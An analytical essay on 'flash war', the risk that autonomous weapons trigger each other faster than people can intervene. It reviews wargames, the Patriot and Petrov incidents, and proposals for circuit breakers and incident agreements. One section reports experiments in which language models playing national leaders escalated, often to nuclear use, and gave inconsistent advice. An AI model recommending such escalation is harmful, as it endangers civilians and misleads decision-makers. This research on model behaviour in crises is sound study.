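Discussions of flash war often group it with friendly fire and civilian deaths, though the three outcomes require different things to go wrong. The Defense One article, for instance, lists all three as possible results of the same malfunction.

| Outcome | What has to happen | What can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| A mistaken attack | A single system misidentifies a target, or an enemy deceives it | Operators shut the system down, or it runs out of ammunition |
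| A fast local battle | Opposing systems set each other off, with a loop gain above 1 and rounds too short for people | Distance, ammunition and restrained settings |
| A war nobody intended | Leaders respond to a mistake or a battle by escalating | Leaders decide to stop |

In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Scharre points out that these accidents did not change the course of the war. Autonomy could make such a mistake much larger, because a thousand identical machines may all fail in the same way, which a thousand soldiers almost certainly would not. Such accidents are good evidence that machines attack the wrong targets. But even a fleet that fired on its own side until its launchers were empty would not be exchanging fire with an enemy, so these accidents are only weak evidence that opposing machines would escalate a conflict by reacting to each other.

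Some historians have objected to the idea that a war can begin by accident. Geoffrey Blainey, in *The Causes of War* (1973), argued that governments start wars deliberately, though they often misjudge how long and bloody the war will be. Michael Howard, another historian of war, could find no record of accidental wars. If they are right, a sudden burst of fire between machines would not become a war unless leaders chose to start one.

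An event that nobody wanted can still lead to a deliberate choice to escalate. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue that leaders who fear losing quickly may escalate sooner, perhaps to nuclear weapons, especially if they think their government or their control over those weapons is in danger. An autonomous weapon might hit a command post without anyone realising that the post also served nuclear forces. In Lindsay's account, war breaks out because at least one side misjudges the other's power or interests. Leaders would be especially likely to make that mistake after a battle that neither side had ordered or understood.

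Automation could also help leaders avoid war. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green point out that faster processing of sensor data could reassure a government that no surprise attack was under way, giving it more time to think.

The historians seem right that machines would not start a war on their own. But their examples come from a time when battles were rarely fast enough to end before a general heard of them. Fast weapons could still leave leaders with a larger crisis and less time to deal with it, making inadvertent escalation more likely. Horowitz wrote this year that there was still too little evidence to decide between the optimists and the pessimists about AI and nuclear stability.

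### Fast loops without autonomous weapons

A flash war would not require sophisticated or even autonomous machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that escalation could come from a mixture of automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond. In a fictional history published by the US National Defense University (NDU Press, 2018), Chinese and American leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange after a crisis of less than two hours, even though neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons.

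The rule "fire at the source of any incoming shell" would be enough to keep two guns shooting at each other. An engineer might call these guns automatic, but they would be autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

A loop could also form even when people have selected every target. Suppose officers on each side choose twenty enemy launchers in advance, and software fires at them as soon as it detects an attack. US policy would apparently class these weapons as semi-autonomous, but the two sides' systems could still trigger each other within seconds.

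The Harpy, by contrast, is autonomous but does not respond to attacks on its own side. Whether weapons could start a flash war depends more on what triggers them and how fast they respond than on who selects the target. The description governments adopted in September covers the Harpy but would probably exclude the two batteries.

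## Evidence on machines and escalation

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the research organisation RAND, describes a wargame that is the closest thing to a direct test of the flash war argument. Players commanded forces that included autonomous systems and could choose how much autonomy to give the systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation, as the argument predicts.

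RAND called the study exploratory, and one game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen or whether slower machines would have avoided it. The game used no real weapons, so the result also depended on assumptions about how such weapons would behave. Someone who rejects the flash war argument could reasonably reject those assumptions too.

The players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve, which gave them a political reason to give up control, apart from any need for speed. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at recognizing such signals, especially signals of de-escalation. For example, a government might return its ships to manual control as a peaceful gesture, and the rival's software might go on responding as before.

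### Losing a drone and losing a crew

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) offers more reassuring evidence and, unlike a single game, had a comparison group. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team played a US planning cell and had 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three read an otherwise identical scenario in which it was a crewed plane and all four people on board had died.

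All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and an army colonel on one of them said, "The gloves are off." None of the teams that lost a drone recommended strikes. Some of their members joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights, or a show of force.

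Lin-Greenberg warns that there were too few games for statistical inference, but luck is unlikely to explain such a clean split. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost, random assignment would have given the crewed plane to exactly those three only 1 time in 35. In a survey, 158 US military officers also chose milder responses, on average, to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the pilot survived.

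Some real incidents fit the pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an air strike.

Lin-Greenberg's result does not contradict RAND's, because a person chose every response in his games and had half an hour to do it. Software that automatically fired back at the Katunian missile battery would have given the officers no chance to decide that a Predator was not worth a war. His games also had no opposing team, so they could not produce an exchange of fire. They are better evidence about what leaders would do after a fast battle between machines than about the battle itself. Leaders would probably find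 it fairly easy to stop if the battle had destroyed only drones, but if a drone had killed a ship's crew, the situation would look more like the loss of the crewed plane.

The two studies support each other on one point. RAND's game suggested that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. Lin-Greenberg's results could explain why, since a rival has less reason to hold fire if it expects no retaliation for destroying a machine. In a further wargame, he found that this expectation can make people more willing to shoot drones down. He still thinks drones help control escalation, and his later book argues that they "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. States can attack each other's drones without escalating as far as they would by attacking a crew.

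But milder incidents can add up if they become common. Suppose that losing a crewed plane has a 10% chance of leading to wider fighting and losing a drone has a 2% chance. If states shoot down ten drones where they would have shot down one crewed plane, the chance that at least one of the ten losses leads to wider fighting is about 18%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Lin-Greenberg also expects repeated losses to provoke stronger responses, particularly from countries with few drones.

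### The Patriot batteries and the Soviet satellites

Real accidents are useful evidence because nobody designed them to make a point. The two cited most often in this debate both began when a machine falsely signaled an attack.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The Patriot's crew fired and killed both airmen. Less than two weeks later, Patriots falsely detected a ballistic missile, and a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

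No enemy machine took part in either accident, but the second may have involved an interaction between friendly ones, since one suspected cause was interference between Patriot radars placed close together. If so, the radars together produced a false picture that one alone might not have produced. That would support the claim that connected systems can fail in ways their operators do not foresee, but not the claim that hostile systems would keep responding to each other.

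On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the warning was false, partly because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve many more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm, much as sun glint sets off the drones in Altmann and Sauer's imagined crisis.

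*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that the false alarm could have triggered a nuclear war if an AI had been in control. The outcome would have depended on the AI's programming. A rule to launch on any satellite warning would have been disastrous, but with a rule that required confirmation from ground radar, the AI would have held back, as Petrov did. However, its designers would have had to think of this particular mistake in advance. Petrov could draw on a general idea of how a nuclear war was likely to begin, even if nobody had told him what to do about a warning of exactly five missiles.

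Here, too, a single system failed. American machines neither detected the alarm nor responded to it. The alarm would have led to a flash war only if it had set off an automatic launch and then an automatic exchange. The case is good evidence that machines can produce the kind of false alarm that could start a flash war, and that a person with a few minutes to think can stop it. A Patriot crew that sees what looks like an incoming missile has much less time than Petrov had.

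### Language models as leaders and advisers

Most of the newer experiments put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the role of leaders or their advisers. The models read a description of a crisis and choose a policy, whereas the software in a missile battery detects a launch and fires. The experiments can therefore show what advice a government might get from a language model, but not whether two missile batteries would set each other off.

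An early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, eight copies of one model each governed a country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating a trade deal to launching a nuclear strike. All five models tested escalated to some extent, and most did so even in a scenario that began without a conflict. They tended to build up their arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models.

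In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one leader used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and intended for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. When one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be only a threat, the other de-escalated just 25% of the time.

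The rules of the game encouraged some of this. The side that took the more aggressive action on a turn gained territory, and gained more when the gap was bigger, so a leader who held back while the rival escalated lost ground. The game also simulated accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post criticising the study, counts 46 of these accidents and objects that they only ever made things worse. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, and Payne reports that two of them did so by accident, after the model GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme.

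Including an accident rule is sensible, because a country that sees an accidental launch cannot know that nobody ordered it. But the results then depend on the rule as well as the models. The game also could not test whether an exchange would move too fast for humans to intervene, because each turn waited until both models had finished reasoning. Even the deadlines in some scenarios were counted in turns, not seconds.

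Models showed much more restraint in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of CSIS and the company Scale AI. Eight models recommended policies in 151 scenarios, which the researchers varied and repeated to collect about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

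Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a starker choice. Each advised the only nuclear power in a fictional contest that the prompt presented as a game. A nuclear strike guaranteed victory, and the opponent could not retaliate. Five models chose the strike in nearly every version of the scenario, including one in which their side was already certain to win.

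GPT-5.2 took part in all three of this year's studies, which makes it possible to see how much the set-up matters:

| What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Answer one multiple-choice question about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Lead a country in a long game without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Lead a country in a game with a deadline | Every game |
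| Advise the only nuclear power, with no risk of retaliation | 93 to 100% of runs |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because a model has many chances to use nuclear weapons in a game but only one when it answers a single question. The extra chances explain only part of the difference, since the games with deadlines lasted about 11 turns on average, and a 2% chance on each turn would have led to nuclear use in only about 20% of them.

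Even a smaller change, such as translating the prompt, could affect the results. When Touchent translated it from English into Japanese, the launch rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93% to 17% in a scenario where neither side was ahead. Models also gave different answers to identical questions. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and for escalation questions all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officials who separately asked the same model for advice could therefore have received very different recommendations.

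Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that these results are evidence of how language models behave in crises, not how people do. They suspect that the models escalate partly because of their training data. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about backing down, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. This explanation is plausible, though they admit that nobody can be sure how such material influences the models.

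Comparisons with people are also scarce. Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts. They cite a wargame about a US–China crisis, without nuclear options, in which Lamparth and colleagues found that language models could be more aggressive than national security experts. This is some reason to worry about leaders who rely on a language model's advice after a sudden clash, when they have little time to check it. But the danger would come from people making hasty decisions, and it could arise even if neither side had an autonomous weapon.

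### Recent wars

The most direct evidence would be a real battle in which opposing autonomous weapons triggered each other's attacks. The autonomous attacks reported in Libya and Ukraine were one-sided, and the reports do not describe an enemy machine that responded by itself and drew another automatic attack.

The exchanges between Iran and Israel in 2024 came closer to a flash war in one respect, because they pitted large numbers of missiles and drones against highly automated defences. But the defences shot only at the incoming weapons, and people decided when to strike back. Israel waited several days after Iran's attack in April and more than three weeks after the one in October.

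Even if opposing weapons have never set each other off, that is not strong evidence that they won't. The danger arises only when opposing systems that return fire automatically come within reach of each other. This has probably been rare, since people still fly most of the drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine. If each encounter carried a 3% risk of a runaway exchange, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting through a hundred encounters safely. A hundred safe encounters would therefore rule out risks much above 3% per encounter, but not smaller ones. With only five encounters, even a 40% risk each time would leave about an 8% chance that nothing had gone wrong.

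A runaway exchange might also be hard to recognise because it might look like an ordinary skirmish. Outsiders could not establish who or what had chosen the Kargu-2's target in Libya, and they would find it even harder to reconstruct a fight between two sets of machines that lasted less than a minute. The two militaries could identify a runaway exchange by combining their records, but neither would want to show an enemy how its weapons respond.

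## Circuit breakers for weapons

A trading halt works because every order passes through an exchange that can refuse it. Opposing armies have no such shared gatekeeper, but in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* (2025), Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton say they think a treaty could provide a substitute. Brown commands a US infantry battalion, Gould has worked as an investment analyst, and Hamilton has been a bond trader and an artilleryman.

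Under their plan, governments would agree on an "escalation metric" based on factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. Treaties would require every military AI system to contain a circuit breaker tied to this metric. If the fighting grew too quickly, the breaker would make autonomous weapons and decision-support systems on all sides temporarily pause or scale back offensive action. Surveillance and reconnaissance would keep running, so commanders could see what was happening and decide what to do next. Including decision-support systems makes sense because a commander with only minutes to respond may approve whatever the software proposes.

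### What would trip the breaker

A share price is a single public number that changes with every trade, whereas the proposed metric would have to combine intelligence estimates, on which enemies rarely agree. It would probably also change too slowly. Two missile batteries can empty their launchers within a minute, and the number of combatants and fronts may not change in that time. The metric is better suited to fighting that spreads over hours or days.

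For a fast exchange, a simpler measure would be the number of shots a side's own weapons have just fired, which its software can count exactly. The illustrative exchange used earlier has a loop gain of 1.27, one-second rounds and 500 drones on the side that began it. Without a breaker, that side runs out of drones in the twentieth round. If its software halts fire after the first round with ten or more shots, the side stops after about ten seconds, having launched roughly 48 drones.

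A circuit breaker can work even if only one side has one. If the other side's software only returns fire, it will answer the last volley and then stop. One of the two Amazon booksellers ended their price spiral this way, by cutting its own price. But the side that pauses can't tell whether its opponent is reacting or has begun a deliberate attack. A treaty would have to remove that doubt, and it is hard to see how it could.

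### Enforcement and evasion

Brown, Gould and Hamilton accept that a breaker needs central control and that a battlefield has none. Their precedent for a treaty is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which they call highly successful. Its inspectors can count shells and take samples, but a military could pass an inspection with the breaker installed, then remove it that night with a software update. The Carnegie Council's *Is Humanity Risking Disaster?* reports little confidence even in an outright ban on autonomous weapons, because compliance and verification are so difficult. A breaker would probably be harder to verify than a ban, since inspectors would have to establish how a permitted weapon would behave in a future battle.

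An attacker could also take what it wants in steps too small to trip the breaker. The three authors reply that the metric could include subtler kinds of aggression, and that the rules could let defenders respond in proportion. But proportional responses would undo some of the benefit, because if each side returns one shot for each it receives, the loop gain is exactly 1 and the firing continues. It would be safer to let defenders shoot down incoming weapons during a pause but not fire at the launchers.

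The paper does not discuss an attacker who trips the breaker on purpose. The attacker could send cheap decoys until the defender's software stopped, then advance with infantry and crewed aircraft, which the breaker would not stop. A commander who expected the breaker to trip soon would also have a reason to fire early, much as traders hurry to sell before a trading halt.

They concede that defenders might suffer short-term tactical defeats, but think this is worth accepting to keep a skirmish from becoming a wider war. That seems reasonable for a clash between drones over an empty stretch of sea. It is much less reasonable in their two example crises, Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap between Poland and Lithuania and Chinese paratroopers heading for Taiwan, where a tactical defeat might decide the war. They want the Pentagon's AI office to simulate such crises and test breakers in them.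 The simulations would be useful even without a treaty, because they could show how often a given threshold would interrupt a defence that ought to continue.

### Limits a state can set alone

Many of these problems arise because the breaker has to bind everyone. A state can restrict its own weapons without anyone else's agreement, and this can be enough to stop an exchange from growing, because the loop gain is the product of both sides' responses.

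| Limit | Effect on an exchange | Cost against a fast attack |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shots without approval | The response drops to zero once the weapons use up their allowance | An enemy can exhaust the allowance with decoys |
| Targets: incoming weapons only | The enemy's launchers take no fire, so they have little to answer | The launchers survive and can fire again |
| Area | Opposing weapons meet less often and may be further apart | Forces outside the area lose their protection |
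| Time | The weapons stop responding when the period ends | An enemy can wait until then |
| Ceasefire when communications fail | Weapons that lose contact drop out of the exchange | An enemy can disarm them by jamming |
| Deactivation by an operator | The response drops to zero if the operator acts in time | Small, unless operators switch off a defence they need |

The limit on targets seems to offer the best trade-off. A ship that automatically shoots down missiles but needs an officer's approval to fire at their source keeps most of its protection against a sudden attack. A cap on the number of shots is more dangerous for that ship if it also covers interceptors, because an attacker who knows the cap can send more missiles than the ship is allowed to shoot down, so the cap makes more sense for weapons that strike back.

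Limits on where weapons can operate slow an exchange only if each side waits to be hit before responding. If each side keeps its drones five kilometres back from a border and the drones fly at the Harpy's top speed, a strike and the reply take about six and a half minutes, which gives officers some chance to intervene.

The hardest choice is what a weapon should do by default when it loses communications. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by ARI, a US advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal attacks, points out that the conditions that make autonomy necessary, such as a lost link, also prevent any person from acting as a fail-safe. A drone that stops fighting when it loses its link is useless against an enemy that jams well, but one that carries on may keep fighting after its government has agreed to a truce. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by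 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, gives an early example of this problem, the Battle of New Orleans in the War of 1812, which took place after a peace treaty because the news travelled too slowly. One compromise would be for disconnected weapons to keep intercepting missiles but stop attacking anything else.

An off switch is of limited use because the operator has to notice the exchange of fire, decide to end it and still have a working link to the weapon, all possibly within ten seconds. A timer that shuts the weapon down automatically doesn't require an operator's reaction or a working link, but someone has to set it before anyone knows how long the battle will last.

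### Agreements with an adversary

Hotlines are the most familiar measure of this kind. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set one up in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. An exchange that lasts a minute would be over before leaders could use a hotline to interrupt it, but they could use it afterwards to explain what had happened, if each was prepared to believe the other.

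In a paper for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre propose rules that would apply before anyone fires. Their "international autonomous incidents agreement" would set out how uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave when they meet foreign forces. It is modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment by their warships and arranged regular consultations. States might also notify each other of deployments in disputed areas and open a hotline for incidents in progress. Separately, they could mark their craft with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are, and keep them out of certain areas.

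Agreed conduct is easier to check than a circuit breaker, because other countries can watch what a drone does but cannot read its code. If drones had to stay a kilometre from foreign warships, any navy with radar could see who was breaking the rule. Such a rule would make accidental clashes less likely and might make each round of any that occurred last longer. Markings are less trustworthy, because an owner can mislabel a drone whatever software it runs. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a label people trust but misunderstand could be worse than none.

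They also suggest that a country could, without any agreement, announce that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will fire back if attacked. If every country did the same, none would have a reason to start. This "shoot-second posture" is a sensible way to prevent the first shot, but it doesn't reduce the loop gain. If one ship misreads sun glint as an attack, it fires, the other ship fires back, and both are now following the rule. The announcement would also need to limit the size of the reply.

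Earlier agreements have a mixed record. CNAS notes that people generally regard the 1972 agreement as a success, but the United States and China signed comparable ones in 1998 and 2014 and their ships and aircraft continued to have incidents. India and China fought on their disputed border in 2020 despite having agreements about it. However, both sides mostly avoided using firearms, in line with agreements from 1996 and 2005, and this probably kept the death toll down. That may be the most encouraging precedent for preventing a flash war, because the rules limited the force each side used once a clash had begun.

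States also abandon rules that put their own forces at a disadvantage. Before the First World War, the law on capturing merchant ships was based on the assumption that a warship could approach them safely. A submarine that surfaced to comply exposed itself to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. States would probably soon abandon a rule that required an autonomous ship to hold still while an enemy aimed at it.

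Governments have done little with the idea so far. The charity adviser Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether an incidents agreement was feasible. Its report *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* says that after a workshop on such measures, one participant thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before it. In 2026, Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* still listed the agreement only as something states could adopt. It also noted that sixty countries had endorsed a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, and that Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons.

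### What existing texts require

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is meant to make unintended engagements rarer and less harmful. Under the 2012 definition that the Federation of American Scientists quotes, such engagements include hits on the wrong target and excessive harm to bystanders. Two batteries might fight a battle nobody wanted and cause neither, if they fired at each other's launchers and every shot hit the kind of target its operators intended.

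A determined official could still use the directive against such a weapon. Its list of possible causes of failure includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", which could describe an enemy machine's reaction. The directive also requires weapons to function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries". The official could cite these phrases to justify testing how a weapon behaves when an opponent's software keeps firing back. But they don't clearly require such a test, and a weapon that performs perfectly in each engagement could pass without one.

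The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS comes closer to a circuit breaker, although it is not binding. Under the draft, states should limit targets, time, area and the number of autonomous engagements, and ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A cap on autonomous engagements would work as a one-sided breaker, but the draft sets no number, and the "and/or" means that a weapon with a timer but no off switch would comply.

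The draft's limits are meant to keep weapons within international humanitarian law (IHL), which mainly aims to protect civilians and spare soldiers needless suffering. The draft forbids using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit "as required by IHL". If two swarms of drones destroyed each other over empty ocean, they might harm no civilians and break none of these rules, though one could argue that the ban would apply because nobody can anticipate an encounter with secret enemy software.

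A limit that protects civilians may do nothing to prevent escalation. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked the group to restore a rule allowing autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. The rule would spare a civilian bus that had briefly carried soldiers, but it would still let a weapon fire automatically at a warship that had just fired at it, which is the kind of response that keeps an exchange of fire going.

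The group revised its provisions on the human role until the last days of its session. According to the United Nations transcript, when Robert in den Bosch summarised the adopted text for the preparatory meeting, he listed control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, but nothing on how opposing systems might react to one another. Türkiye reads the text as permitting autonomous functions within pre-authorised limits, including "self-protection", according to another United Nations transcript. If other states read it the same way, two uncrewed ships could each be permitted to return fire automatically, and neither government would have to consider what happens when they meet.
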